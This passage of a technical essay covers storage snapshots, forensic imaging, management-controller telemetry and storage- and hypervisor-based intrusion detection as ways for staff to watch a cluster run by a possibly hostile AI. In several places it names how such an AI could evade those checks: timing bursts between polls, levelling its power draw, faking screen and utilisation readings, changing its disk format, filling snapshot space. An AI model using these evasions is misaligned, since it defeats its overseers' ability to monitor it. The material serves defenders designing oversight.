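The program then changes a paragraph, but the operating system keeps the change in memory for the moment, so a snapshot taken now contains the complete file with its old wording. A snapshot taken between writes 3 and 4 contains all of the text, but the file would not appear in an ordinary directory listing. An examiner could still find the words by searching the raw blocks.

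Both snapshots are consistent in Ji and colleagues' sense, meaning that each matches the original as it stood after some number of writes, applied in order. File systems and databases can usually recover from such a state because they are designed to handle power cuts. A copy with writes 1, 3, 4 and 5 but not write 2 matches no state the original was ever in. It contains a named file whose middle section is whatever the block for write 2 held before.

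It is easy to make a bad copy of this kind. A program that reads a live volume from beginning to end over several hours makes one, because the volume changes during the read. An asynchronous mirror can produce one for a while if it merges several overwrites of a block into one, or if it sends the changed blocks in order of their position on the disk after a broken connection. An EMC manual, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Data Replication and Data Mobility Software*, warns operators not to take a snapshot of the second volume while the mirror is updating it.

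Snapshots of several volumes also have to agree with each other. For example, a program on node 5 might send a file to node 40 at 12:00:05, wait until node 40 has stored it on its own volume, and then delete the original before 12:00:10. An observer who takes a snapshot of node 40's volume at 12:00:00 and of node 5's volume at 12:00:10 finds the file in neither. If the observer takes the snapshots in the opposite order, the file appears in both, as if the program had copied it and kept the original. Snapshots of both volumes taken at the same moment contain the file at least once.

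Arrays solve this with a consistency group, a list of volumes that the array treats as one. To take a snapshot of the group, an array can briefly hold back new writes to all the group's volumes, mark the snapshots and let the writes continue. Ji and colleagues point out that keeping writes in order inside one array gives no guarantee about data on another. If the 64 volumes are on two arrays, both have to hold their writes at the same time. This would briefly delay the nodes' storage, probably by too little to count as an interruption for conman's staff.

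### Attaching and examining a copy

The HP forum thread began with a customer who insisted that a server could read new data from the second half of a live mirror as soon as it appeared on the first. The contributors explained why ordinary operating systems cannot do this. A server that mounts a volume keeps parts of its structure in memory, such as the lists of files and free blocks, and works correctly only if no other machine changes them on the disk. If another server's writes keep arriving through the mirror, the lists no longer match the disk, and the examiner's machine may show wrong data or crash.

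Mounting a copy on the same server as the original can also corrupt data, because the copy carries the same disk identifier and the operating system may take it for a second path to the original disk. For these reasons the examiner works with a snapshot or a split mirror, which no longer changes, and attaches it to a separate machine.

In outline, the array's administrator takes the snapshot and presents it as a new volume that only the examiner's machine may see. That machine scans for new volumes and attaches the snapshot read-only. The examiner calculates a cryptographic checksum of the contents, so that anyone can later verify that they have not changed, and then makes a working copy. Blocking writes in the array is safer than relying on a read-only setting in the examiner's operating system, because some Linux file systems repair themselves from their log when mounted after a crash,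 and write to the disk even if the user asked for read-only access. The examiner's machine should also be separate from other networks, because a hostile system could have prepared the volume to exploit a flaw in the software that reads it.

iblue.team's *Identification, acquisition, and examination of iSCSI LUNs and VMFS datastores* works through a small case. Its author set up a 10 GB volume on a storage network that runs over ordinary internet protocols, connected a server to it, and imaged it from other machines. The imaging program could not interpret the file system that the server had used, VMFS, but it could still copy every block. conman's staff would be in the same position with a foreign operating system, except that VMFS has tools that can read it.

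The author then reformatted the volume with NTFS, the usual Windows file system, and deleted a 599-megabyte file. The imaging program still found the file, marked as deleted but with valid data. Deleting a file normally changes only the file system's lists, and the contents remain until the system reuses the blocks. When the author ran a wiping program on another file, it replaced the contents with random data. A snapshot taken before the wiping would have preserved the original contents.

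This test volume had no access restrictions. On a real array, the author notes, the examiner may need credentials and changes to the access lists, and therefore the storage administrators' help. Desfosses, Nunamaker and Cibas (2012), two of them from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, prepared *Strategies for the Forensic Collection of Digital Evidence From Shared Storage* as a presentation for forensic examiners. They warn that the collection may have to take place without the local administrator's assistance or knowledge. They also consider duplicating a whole array of terabytes or petabytes impractical in some cases, and advise examiners to look for specific data.

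### Load on the array

A full copy of the cluster's volumes reads 256 TB from the same drives that serve the nodes. If the array can read 20 GB/s in total, a copy at 5 GB/s uses a quarter of that capacity for 14 hours, and programs on the nodes may wait longer for their data. A hostile system that measures its storage delays could notice the slowdown. At 1 GB/s the load is much smaller, but the copy takes almost three days, and the array has to keep the snapshot throughout.

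A mirror on a second array takes most of this work off the original array. The original must still send every write to the mirror, but the examiner's reads affect only the second array. The EMC manual recommends the same arrangement for backups, where a server at the second site takes snapshots there, with little expected impact on the production server.

### Files, deleted data and changes over time

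A readable copy of node 5's volume contains the node's programs, configuration, log files and users' documents, along with deleted data that nothing has overwritten yet. Long computing jobs often save their intermediate results to shared storage, and the copy includes those as well. A file that an intruder has hidden from listings on the node is still on the disk, so it can appear when the examiner lists the files in the copy. Researchers later built intrusion detection into storage devices on the same principle.

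A series of snapshots also shows what changed and roughly when. If a log file has 5,000 lines in the 2:00 snapshot and 4,998 in the 3:00 snapshot, someone or something removed lines in that hour, and the earlier snapshot may still contain them. Many arrays can list the blocks that differ between two snapshots, so if 1% of the 256 TB has changed, the examiner has to look through about 2.6 TB.

The copy includes the contents of the nodes' memory and the state of their processors and accelerators only where the operating system writes them to the volume. Many systems move rarely used parts of memory to disk, and some save the entire memory there after a crash, which can make the copy more useful. But a hostile operating system can avoid writing memory to disk, and it can run a program received over the network without ever storing it on a volume.

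The copy also excludes data still in the server's cache or on its internal disks, which are often large in AI servers. Volume encryption on the server is another obstacle, because the array then stores and copies only encrypted blocks.

Reading leaves hardly any trace in these copies either. If a program on node 5 reads every document on the volume and sends them elsewhere, the blocks may not change. The network recording could show a large transfer at that time, but the observer would have to link it to the volume.

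### Snapshots in the cloud

Public cloud customers can do the same without owning storage equipment. *Cloud-Native Forensic Imaging Part 1* (Roddie-Fonseca) describes the procedure for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The investigator finds the compromised machine's virtual disk, takes a snapshot of it, and creates a new disk from the snapshot. The provider's storage system makes the copy, so the compromised machine can keep running and the copy doesn't depend on its software.

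Roddie-Fonseca compares cloud snapshots with copying a physical drive. Copying a 1 TB drive over USB 3.0 takes about 40 minutes if it is solid-state and 1.5 to 3 hours if it is a typical spinning disk. A cloud snapshot completes in seconds, whatever the size of the disk. Copying the invented cluster's 256 TB over one USB connection would take about a week at the solid-state speed. Investigators can also automate snapshots, and AWS has published a system that takes them across many machines after an alarm.

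Microsoft recommends shutting the machine down before taking a snapshot, so that the file system is in a clean state. This is often bad advice for an observer of a hostile system, because shutting down destroys the contents of memory and gives the intruder a chance to clean up during the shutdown. A crash-consistent snapshot of the running machine avoids both problems.

The providers differ in how well they protect the copy. Roddie-Fonseca, in *Cloud-Native Forensic Imaging Part 2*, notes that Google can attach a disk read-only at the level of the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. AWS and Azure have no such option, so the examiner has to set read-only access in the examining machine's operating system or use write-blocking software. A mistake there alters only the disk made from the snapshot, and the examiner can create another.

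According to Roddie-Fonseca, Google's snapshots capture only allocated space, so an examiner cannot use them to recover deleted files from unallocated space. A Google snapshot might therefore miss the deleted 599-megabyte file in iblue.team's test. An array that copies every block would include the file, unless the server had already sent the array a command to release the space.

Whoever controls the customer's cloud account can usually create and delete snapshots. Roddie-Fonseca advises investigators to use a dedicated account with few rights, and the rights she lists for AWS allow it to create snapshots and attach disks but not to delete anything. An intruder who stole only that account could not use it to delete the evidence, but one who had the main administrator's password probably could, unless the investigators had put the snapshots under a separate account or in storage that blocks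 deletion for a fixed time.

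## Management controllers: what iLO and its equivalents can read, from 1998

The management controller on a node's board measures the node's power draw and temperature, and it can send out the readings independently of the node's operating system. Both rise when the node is computing, even if it goes hours without sending a frame or writing a block and so shows no sign of activity in a network recording or a copy of its volume.

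### From IPMI to Redfish

Server makers used to have separate interfaces to the monitoring hardware on their boards. On 17 February 1998, Intel, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and NEC announced a common one, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI; Intel, 1998). Version 1.0 followed on 16 September. In the press release for that version, Intel (1998) lists temperature, voltage, fans, power supplies and the chassis as things to monitor, and promises hardware that keeps working when the server's processor is down. The companies wanted to make servers cheaper to run by helping staff predict and diagnose hardware failures, and the release does not mention intruders.

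IPMI version 1.0 let add-in cards, other connected servers and the server's own software access the management controller. Version 1.5, which Intel (2001) announced on 1 March 2001, added remote access over a network, and version 2.0 added encryption in 2004. HP's own controller, iLO, dates from the early 2000s. It accepts IPMI commands but also has a web page, a scripting interface and a remote screen.

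DMTF (2015), an industry standards association, released Redfish, a successor to IPMI, on 4 August 2015. A Redfish client sends ordinary web requests to the controller and gets structured text back. In Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020), the four original companies wrote that they planned no further updates to IPMI and cited Redfish as an example of a more modern interface. DMTF is still expanding Redfish, and its *Redfish Schema Bundle Readme* (2026) accompanies release 2026.1 of the data definitions, dated 2 April 2026.

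According to *HPE Integrated Lights-Out (iLO) extension*, Dynatrace's documentation for a monitoring product, iLO 4 was the first generation with a Redfish interface, and it reports much less than later ones. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which took over the servers when HP split up in 2015, introduced iLO 7 with its Gen12 servers (SiliconANGLE, February 2025). iLO 8 comes with the Gen13 servers that HPE announced in October 2026. The first is due before the end of the year, according to Mynavi News' *HPE、AMD EPYC 9006搭載の「ProLiant Gen13」を発表* (2026).

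### The controller and its connections to the server

According to HPE, iLO has its own processor, network interface and firmware. It runs on standby power, which the power supply delivers whenever the server is plugged in, so it can respond while the server is switched off.

The IPMI 2.0 specification, published by Intel, calls this small computer the baseboard management controller and puts it at the centre of the design. Slow two-wire links connect it to the temperature sensors, fans and power supplies, and to smaller controllers on other boards.

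To find out how much power node 5 is drawing, the observer's machine logs in to the node's controller over the management network, fetches its list of sensors and sends a command to read the power sensor. An analogue reading in IPMI is a single byte, from 0 to 255, and the sensor's entry in the list gives the factors for converting it. If the factor for this sensor is 4 watts (W) per step, a reading of 125 means 500 W, and the observer can't see changes smaller than 4 W. Some servers also report power in a finer format.

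The controller also keeps an event log in memory that survives a loss of power. It adds an entry when, for example, a temperature crosses a set limit or a fan fails. The controller holds an inventory of part and serial numbers, which an observer could compare with purchase records to see whether somebody has swapped a component.

IPMI also connects the controller directly to the node's operating system, and the specification recommends using it together with management software on that system. The same basic commands, including those that add log entries and clear the log, work over every connection. An intruder with administrator rights on node 5 may therefore be able to erase the controller's log from inside the node. Version 2.0 added a way for controllers to refuse chosen commands from a chosen connection, but the server maker has to use it.

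The network connection also isn't always separate. HPE's iLO 5 user guide (2022) describes a shared network port, which sends management traffic through one of the server's ordinary network sockets. On a cluster wired like that, some of the management traffic would pass through switches A and B with the other traffic. In the invented cluster, management traffic has its own network.

### Readings and interventions

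The controller's functions either report on the server or change it. The table lists the reports and the role of the node's own software in each.

| Reading | What the observer receives | Role of the node's software |
|---|---|---|
| Power, voltage, temperature, fan speed | Numbers from sensors | Usually none |
| Hardware faults | A status for each part, such as "OK" or "failed" | None for fans and power supplies, sometimes needed for disks |
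| Event log | Dated entries on faults, restarts and logins to the controller | May be able to add entries or clear the log |
| Screen image | A picture of the node's display | Draws the picture |
| Serial console | Text that the node sends to its serial port | Writes the text once it is running |
| Utilisation | How busy the processors, memory and input/output connections are, in per cent | Depends on the server |

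Interventions through the controller include switching the node off, resetting it, attaching a virtual disk and changing its settings. Because conman's staff may not interrupt any part of the cluster, they cannot switch a node off or reset it. A virtual disk is an image file on the administrator's computer that the controller presents to the node as a plugged-in USB drive. The operating system can notice the new drive. The usual reason for attaching a virtual disk is to start the node from it, which requires a restart. Most changes to the startup firmware's settings also take effect only at a restart.

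Other interventions are less drastic but still risky. HPE's iLO 5 guide covers setting minimum fan speeds, updating the firmware of some GPUs and securely erasing the server with a one-button function. A higher fan speed would probably do no harm, though the AI could notice the change if it reads the same sensors. Restarting the controller normally leaves the server running, but the observer gets no readings until the restart finishes.

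Viewing a node's screen through the remote console doesn't change the node, but the console also passes on the viewer's keystrokes and mouse movements, so a careless click can change something. An observer can avoid most such accidents by logging in with a read-only account, which is all that Dynatrace's monitoring software needs.

### Readings that depend on the node's software

A node's software produces its screen image, so the image is not direct evidence of what the node is doing. In many servers the controller's chip also serves as the graphics card. The operating system draws into the chip's graphics memory, and the controller compresses the picture and sends it over the management network. conman's AI already generates everything that the staff see on its command line, and it could generate the screen image too. The image also reveals little on most servers in a cluster, which show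 only a login prompt or a blank screen.

A serial console has the same weakness, because a foreign operating system may never write to the serial port. On many servers the startup firmware does write to it, but only while the node is starting up. In April 2021, HPE added a downloadable log of the iLO 5 virtual serial port, so an observer can read text that appeared earlier. If the node's operating system prints an error message to the port just before a crash, the log may preserve it.

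Dynatrace collects three utilisation figures from iLO, for the processors, the memory bus and the input/output bus. On some servers, counters in the processor or its companion chips supply such figures without the operating system. On others, a program running under the operating system has to report them. HPE's Agentless Management Service, despite its name, is a program that runs under the operating system. It gives iLO information that the controller cannot obtain by itself, such as the operating system's version. Controllers also get some disk information from such programs, especially when the disks are attached to adapters that the controller cannot query.

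An observer should therefore trace the path of each reading before trusting it. Comparing readings also helps. If node 5 reports 3% processor use but draws nearly as much power as at full load, the 3% figure may well be false, or the work may be running on an accelerator it leaves out.

The designer of the server decides which readings reach the controller. Oxide, a company that builds complete racks of servers, has published its reasoning. Its engineers made the service processor, their equivalent of a management controller, responsible for heat and power because it must protect the hardware even when the operating system has stopped working. They left the inventory, the status of most devices, and the host processor's thousands of registers with details of hardware faults to the operating system, which has more memory and better tools. This division is sensible for an operator, but it leaves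 an observer of a hostile node with little more than heat and power readings.

The temperature sensors on the memory modules caused Oxide more trouble, because the main processor needs the same wires at startup to identify the modules. A program on the host could have read the sensors and passed the values on, but the engineers objected that they "must not assume host software is functioning properly", so they could not rely on its readings. They preferred to connect the wires to the service processor and let it relay the identification data to the host. That would also stop a compromised host from rewriting the data on the modules without permission.

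### Why the controller cannot copy memory

A management controller's IPMI commands return sensor values, log entries and inventory data. The memory inventory covers details of the modules, such as their serial numbers, but the controller's ordinary functions do not provide a copy of the memory's contents. Such a copy would let investigators answer many of the questions that network and storage copies leave open, because it would include the running programs, decrypted files and often the encryption keys.

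iLO has one function that can lead to a memory copy indirectly. An administrator can send the server a non-maskable interrupt, a signal that the processor cannot ignore. Many operating systems respond by stopping all work and writing the contents of memory to disk, so that engineers can look for the cause of a fault. For conman's staff this is useless, because it halts the node and the hostile operating system decides what to write, if it writes anything.

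Copying a server's full memory through its controller would also be slow. If node 5 has 512 gigabytes of memory and its controller has a network port of 1 gigabit per second, a full copy takes at least 68 minutes. The memory would change during that time, so the copy would mix contents from different moments, as a program's slow read of a live disk does. Researchers have read memory with separate cards installed in the server, but those are not part of an ordinary controller.

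### Recognising programs by their power draw

Programs use processors and memory in different patterns, and some of these differences show up in the server's electricity use. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tested whether electricity use is enough to identify the running program. They did the work between 2015 and 2017 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Stoll had recorded his intruder three decades earlier.

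They monitored a rack of 36 nodes with a single sensor on the rack's power line. Software on the nodes could not alter the sensor, which measured the current 30,720 times a second and stored 120 averaged values a second. They ran twelve scientific test programs 50 times each and trained a random forest to recognise them. A random forest is a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees.

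The paper's abstract gives a precision of up to 97% and a recall of 95%, "even in noisy scenarios", where the noise came from other jobs on the same rack. Precision is how often the method is right when it identifies a program, and recall is the share of that program's runs that it finds. The abstract's figures are best cases. According to the introduction, most programs reach values as high as 90% when they run alone, and the results with other jobs running are "modest" and depend on the program.

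Even with the best figures, the method would raise many false alarms when the forbidden program is rare. If those figures came from a test in which twelve programs were equally common, the method would wrongly attach a given program's name to about 0.27% of the other runs. If only one job in 1,000 is the forbidden program, the method would find it 95% of the time but also raise 2.7 false alarms per 1,000 jobs, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

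Copos and Peisert were partly interested in the misuse of research computers, and they cite a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation machine. But none of their twelve programs was a miner, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well the method would detect one. A miner may be easy to distinguish from an idle node because it keeps the processors constantly busy, but a long physics simulation can do the same.

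The study was also limited because it gave each program the same input in every run, while a real user changes it. The researchers left out programs that mainly test storage, because the disks were in other racks and their activity did not show up at the sensor. They also did not test a user who disguises a program. A hostile system could add useless calculations to level out its power draw, or slow a program down until its pattern no longer matches.

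*Online Anomaly Detection in HPC Systems* (2019) comes closer to using the controllers themselves. It describes a supercomputer with IBM POWER8 processors and a small extra computer for each node. The extra computer measured the node's power use at the plug. It also sent IPMI commands to the management controller, which passed them to a control unit inside the processor chip and returned that unit's readings. This gave the observer performance data from the processor without going through the operating system. The purpose was to detect departures from normal behaviour, which can be anything from a wrong setting to a hardware fault, so an alarm would not identify the program responsible.

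*Minos* (2026) sorts 18 GPU workloads, including scientific computing and machine learning, into classes with similar power and performance. It uses these classes to predict how a new program will behave, with mean errors of 4% for power and 3% for performance. An operator must first profile the new program by running and measuring it, so *Minos* isn't a method for watching a hostile node. The classes make planning easier because programs in the same class behave alike, but this also means an outside observer would find those programs hard to tell apart.

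### Polling 64 controllers every 30 seconds

Management controllers usually deliver readings far more slowly than the Berkeley sensor. Dynatrace polls once a minute by default, though some operators collect data faster. The *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) mentions that operators of the Summit supercomputer recorded more than 100 measurements from each of 4,626 nodes every second throughout 2020, which is at least 40 billion values a day.

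Dynatrace's formula gives 42 values for a server with eight fans, two processors and no internal drives. If the observer of the 64-node cluster polled every controller once every 30 seconds, they would collect 2,688 values per round and about 7.7 million per day, which an ordinary computer can store easily. By comparison, the Berkeley sensor recorded 3,600 power values every 30 seconds.

Suppose each node draws 200 W when idle and 500 W at full load, and the observer polls each controller every 30 seconds for the power at that moment. If a job runs on nodes 9 to 24 from 2:00 to 5:00, each of the 16 nodes shows about 360 high readings in a row. The observer learns which nodes took part and, to within 30 seconds, when the job started and stopped. If the operators had scheduled no job for that night, this is a strong sign of unauthorised work, even if the nodes exchanged no data and wrote nothing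 to disk.

A five-second burst of work on node 5 has a one-in-six chance of coinciding with a poll. If a burst occurs once an hour, at moments unrelated to the polling, the chance of missing all 24 in a day is about 1.3%. But a hostile system that works out the polling times can fit every burst between polls. Polling at random intervals makes this harder.

Some controllers report average power instead. A 30-second average would include every burst, and a five-second burst would raise it from 200 W to 250 W, but a steady extra load one-sixth as large would give the same figure. Temperature is even less precise. Metal heats and cools slowly, so a burst of a few seconds may hardly change it.

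Small loads can be undetectable in power readings. A hidden program that uses 2% of the node's capacity adds about 6 W, which is one or two increments on a sensor with 4 W resolution and less than the normal variation on a busy server. If it ran on all 64 nodes, it would have more computing power than one node. An intruder could also replace half of an authorised job with other work without changing the power readings.

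A single saved file or network message does not show up in the readings, but a large theft of data might. Sending all 4 TB of node 5's volume over its 25 Gb/s link takes at least 21 minutes, or about 43 polls. If the controller gets its input/output figure from hardware, the observer could see a long period of heavy traffic, but would need the network recording to find out where the data went.

A node restart is harder to miss, because the event log keeps the entry until somebody clears it. The entry may arrive late, though. Dynatrace waits an hour by default before it collects entries from iLO's event log, because new ones are not available immediately.

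### Telemetry from inside the chip

Newer designs can shorten the interval between polls. *Out-of-band telemetry on Arm Neoverse based servers*, by El-Haj-Mahmoud and Lewis, describes a prototype from the chip designer Arm and the firmware company Insyde, which the companies planned to show at a conference in October 2025. Monitors inside the processor chip measure temperature, voltage and activity, and write samples to memory on a schedule. A small control processor on the same chip gathers the samples and passes them to a second, which sends them to the management controller. The controller makes them available through Redfish, and a program elsewhere in the data centre decodes and stores them.

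The controller handles ordinary temperatures and voltages itself, but passes on large blocks of measurements without decoding them. Redfish release 2025.2 added a standard way to do this (DMTF, 2025). An observer therefore no longer has to send a request during a short burst to detect it. If the chip takes ten samples a second and has room to store 300, one request every 30 seconds can return them all, and a five-second burst would occupy 50 of them.

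The prototype ran on simulated chips, so it does not yet show how much data real servers can deliver this way. The measurements are still temperatures, voltages and activity levels, which do not reveal the data a program is working on.

The operating system can receive the same measurements through a separate path, and the platform's owner decides which of them also leave the server out-of-band. An owner thinking only of routine maintenance might not export them all. Software that uses Arm's interface can also choose how often to take samples and which ones to filter out. If the operating system can do this to the data meant for the controller, a hostile one could reduce the number of samples that leave the chip.

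## Using outside copies to catch intruders, from 2000

Recordings and snapshots help only when somebody examines them, and an intruder may be active for weeks before anyone has a reason to look. An intrusion detection system continuously searches for signs of a break-in and raises an alarm when it finds one. Around 2000, most of these systems were either programs on the protected machines, which an intruder could disable or deceive, or recorders on the network. A network recorder is harder to disable, but it mostly checks for incoming attacks and may miss an intruder who is already inside. Researchers therefore looked for outside positions that gave more detail, first in storage and then in memory.

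### Storage that keeps every version

*Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2000) describes S4, a storage server from Carnegie Mellon University designed on the assumption that its client computers may be compromised. Each change to a file creates a new version, and S4 keeps the old one for a guaranteed period called the detection window. Only an administrator with separate credentials, or with physical access to the device, can shorten the window or erase old versions.

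S4 is a form of the journal that records every write, and it also logs every request, including reads. Its log would therefore show a program on node 5 reading every document on the node's volume, which a mirror or snapshot cannot show. The log still misses some activity, because a node can reread a file it already has in memory without sending a request, and a file that a program creates and quickly deletes may never leave the node.

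To estimate how long the window could be, Strunk and colleagues took write rates from three studies of real file systems and assumed 10 gigabytes of space for old versions, a fifth of a 50-gigabyte disk. The space would last 10 days at 1 gigabyte of writes per day, and more than 90 days at 110 megabytes per day. In a test on S4's own source code, storing only the differences between versions and compressing them cut the space needed to a fifth. That saving would lengthen the projected windows to between 50 and 470 days.

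The nodes of the invented cluster write far more. At 20 megabytes per second, a node fills a fifth of its 4 TB volume in about 11 hours, or a little over two days with the same fivefold saving. A hostile node can write faster still and exhaust the space, as it can with a snapshot reserve. The server could then discard old versions, refuse further writes or stop keeping new versions, but the last option would leave the intruder's later actions unrecorded. Strunk and colleagues proposed slowing down the machine responsible until a person can intervene, but they had not yet tested how well this works.

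Logging reduced performance by 1 to 3% in the application tests. Clearing out expired versions slowed the system more, halving its speed in the worst case, though ordinary file systems of the same design also lose up to about a third of their speed to this kind of cleaning.

### Rules inside the storage server

In *Storage-based Intrusion Detection* (2003), Pennington, Strunk and colleagues added alarms to S4. The administrator gives the server a list of files and the changes that should trigger an alert. The server checks each request against these rules before carrying it out. If a rule matches, the server sends the administrator the file's full name, the rule and the request.

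Some rules cover system programs, which should change only during an upgrade. Another covers log files, which normally grow only at the end, so any write in the middle is suspicious. In the earlier example, where a log shrank from 5,000 lines to 4,998 between two snapshots, this rule would raise an alarm as soon as the altered file reached the server. The server can also check that every line of a password file has the right form, and look for directory names that intruders use to hide files, such as two dots followed by a space.

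The researchers examined 18 intrusion tools from public websites. Two were worms, which spread by themselves, and 16 were rootkits, which hide an intruder and keep a way back into the machine. The rules would have exposed 15 of the 18 immediately, and three of those would have set off 22 alerts each. Seven tools overwrote selected entries in the system log. The three tools that escaped detection changed the kernel in memory but not the stored files, so a restart would remove them.

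Four of the rootkits could also deceive a file checker on the node itself. They altered the kernel so that it ran a replacement program but returned the original file to any program that read it. A storage server does not rely on the node's kernel, so it can detect the replacement if the intruder puts it in a watched directory.

The score of 15 out of 18 comes from the detector's designers, and none of the tools had been written to evade it. Pennington and colleagues explain that a later rootkit could do so by leaving the original files untouched and storing its replacements in an ordinary user's directory. But it would have to change a startup file to return after a restart, so intruders would have to choose whether to "hide from the storage IDS [intrusion detection system] or persist beyond the next reboot". This choice matters much less on a cluster that nobody may restart, because an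 intruder can stay in memory as long as the node runs.

Checking the rules made the server take at most 1.3% longer in the larger benchmarks, and a set of 4,730 rules needed 152 kilobytes of memory. To look for false alarms, the team compared the file rules with two months of activity on one desktop computer. A central server replaced the password file every night, usually with identical contents, and each replacement would have set off an alert. Software upgrades would also have set off alerts. A rule against setting a file's modification time backwards did worse, because programs that unpack archives do this routinely. None of the 18 tools did this, so the researchers suggested that the rule might be a bad idea.

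### From changed blocks to a replaced program

Pennington and colleagues had put their detector in a file server, which receives requests for particular files. An array on a storage area network receives only blocks, so a detector there must first work out which file a write affects. The paper's example is /usr/sbin/sshd, the program that accepts remote logins on many Unix machines. An intruder can replace it with a version that accepts a secret password.

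On node 5's volume, suppose this program fills 200 blocks, numbered 50,000 to 50,199. The file system also keeps a record of each file, called an inode, which lists the file's blocks. The program has inode 7001, stored in block 2,300. Block 8,400 contains the directory /usr/sbin, where an entry connects the name "sshd" to inode 7001. An intruder can replace the program in several ways:

| Intruder's method | Existing blocks that must change | What the detector needs to know |
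|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the program in place | Some or all of 50,000–50,199 | Which blocks belong to inode 7001 |
| Put a new program in free blocks and make inode 7001 point to them | 2,300 | How an inode lists its blocks |
| Create a new file with inode 7050 and give it the name "sshd" | 8,400 | How a directory connects names to inodes |

A detector that watched only the program's original 200 blocks would miss the second and third methods. The intruder could also rename a whole directory and put another in its place. The detector therefore has to start at the top directory and follow the names "usr", "sbin" and "sshd" to an inode, then to the program's blocks. It records every block on this path, and when a write changes one of them, it follows the path again and compares a checksum of the program with the expected value. The writes may arrive separately, so the detector may have to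 wait for the last one before evaluating the result.

Even a correct reading does not prove an attack, because upgrades often replace programs by the third method. Pennington and colleagues suggest telling the detector about upgrades in advance, so that it can check that the new program is the intended one and suppress the alert.

This translation is not hard to write for a known file system. The team wrote it for the Linux and FreeBSD file systems of the time, and each took fewer than 200 lines of code and less than three days' work. The formats changed incompatibly only about once every five years, so a detector built into an array could remain useful for much of the hardware's life. The detector has to run in the array's controller, though, because if the array spreads a volume over several disks, no single disk has enough of the file system to follow the path.

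Banikazemi, Poff and Abali at IBM then built two prototype detectors for storage area networks, described in *Storage-based intrusion detection for storage area networks (SANs)* (2005). One was built into the storage management software and examined block requests as they arrived. The other was a separate appliance that examined snapshots and needed no changes to the storage system's software. The researchers call the effect of detection on overall storage performance negligible.

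The appliance is easier to add to an existing array, but it can miss what happens between snapshots, and scanning takes time. At 20 megabytes per second per node, the invented cluster writes up to 4.6 TB in an hour. An appliance that reads 1 GB/s would need 77 minutes to scan that much data, so it would fall behind hourly snapshots. In *Storage-based file system integrity checker* (Banikazemi, Poff and Abali, 2005), the same researchers had the storage system track modified blocks so that the scan could skip unchanged data. In *Block storage listener for detecting file-level intrusions*, Allalouf, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues also worked on detection in the storage controller, which they considered essential against compromised hosts and coordinated attacks by several hosts.

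### When nobody knows the format

The foreign operating system in conman's story might not use inodes or directories, so the staff could detect a change in block 8,400 without knowing what the block was for.

*I'm in your hypervisor, collecting your evidence* describes how Schamper, an investigator at the security company Fox-IT, dealt with a milder form of this problem when collecting files from running virtual machines on VMware's ESXi hypervisor. ESXi locks a running machine's disk files but lets an administrator read the raw blocks underneath. Those blocks are in VMFS, the VMware format that iblue.team's imaging program could not interpret. The free tools for reading VMFS routinely caused errors or corrupted data.

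Schamper used the free tools as a guide to the structure and worked out the rest by analysing VMware's software. He also wrote readers for several other ESXi formats. After two weeks he first tried the tool on a live system, and he fixed some remaining errors during the trial. The finished tool could collect evidence without installing anything in the virtual machines, which helps when ransomware has disabled the usual way of distributing software. At the time of writing it worked with local disks and one kind of network storage, but not with two others that ESXi supports.

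Without such tools, conman's staff would have to find the operating system's code, which might be encrypted, among the unlabelled blocks before they could analyse it. Schamper's format also stayed the same while he worked, but an AI that controls the operating system could change its format at any time.

The staff could still learn some of the format by experiment. When the AI lets them log in, they could save a file containing an unusual sentence, take a snapshot and search the blocks for that sentence. If they found it, other blocks that changed at the same time might contain the file's name and location. Repeating this with files of different names and sizes could reveal more of the format. The method fails if the operating system encrypts its files, and the AI could also use one format for the staff's files and another for its own.

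Some detectors work without interpreting the blocks they check. Pennington and colleagues mention that EMC and Network Appliance supported virus scanning inside their storage servers by 2002. Storage makers have since added detection of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files to extort payment. Encrypted data looks random and hardly compresses, while ordinary text often shrinks to less than half its size. If thousands of blocks on one volume suddenly stop compressing, an array can raise an alarm without identifying the files they belong to.

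Harmless activity, such as copying a large video collection, can cause the same change because videos are already compressed. A maker's accuracy figure therefore depends on the mix of files in its test, and the false alarm rate could be quite different on a customer's array. If an operating system has always encrypted its whole volume, such a detector would find no sudden change.

### Looking into a virtual machine

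A detector in a storage array cannot find a rootkit that exists only in memory, but a hypervisor can, because it can read all the memory of its virtual machines. Garfinkel and Rosenblum named this method virtual machine introspection and built a system called Livewire to test it, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003).

Memory also has a semantic gap, since the hypervisor provides only numbered pages of bytes. To list the running programs, Livewire needed the location of the kernel's program list and the positions, within each entry, of the program's name and the address of the next entry. It used a modified tool for analysing crashed systems to get this information from the debugging data for that particular Linux kernel. A different operating system would need a different library for interpreting its memory.

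Four of Livewire's six detection modules checked the virtual machine at intervals. The other two, listed last in the table, acted when the machine attempted a forbidden change.

| Module | What it does | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | Compares the kernel's records in memory with the output of the machine's own commands | Effective against rootkits that hid programs |
| Program integrity | Compares checksums of running programs with known good values | Found altered login and network programs from two rootkits |
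| Signatures | Searches all memory for byte patterns from known tools | Found every tool for which it had a pattern, often before the tool ran |
| Raw sockets | Looks for programs with low-level network access | Found two hidden backdoors |
| Memory protection | Blocks changes to sensitive parts of the kernel | Stopped all the kernel backdoors |
| Network card protection | Prevents the card from accepting traffic meant for other machines | Stopped the programs that recorded such traffic |

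The designers again ran these tests themselves, using publicly available attacks that they changed only enough to make them run. The lie detector is closest to the situation in conman's story. If the machine's command line lists 40 programs and its memory contains 41, something on the machine is hiding one. However, the comparison needs a trustworthy way to read the programs in memory, which depends on the kernel's layout.

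A hostile kernel can exploit this dependence. Linux keeps a table with the addresses of the functions that programs call to open files or list directories. Many rootkits change entries in this table, so some detectors check it for changes. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe an attack that leaves the original table intact and makes the kernel use an altered copy instead. The detector still checks the original, so it reports that the machine is clean.

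Livewire made this attack harder by blocking changes to the places the kernel uses to find the table. But many other kernel structures must change during normal operation, and Livewire's designers said they did not yet protect all of them. An attacker could also turn the kernel's list of open files into a loop, which a detector that didn't check for loops would follow forever. The designers therefore ran the part that interprets memory as a separate process, so the rest of the detector could stop and restart it.

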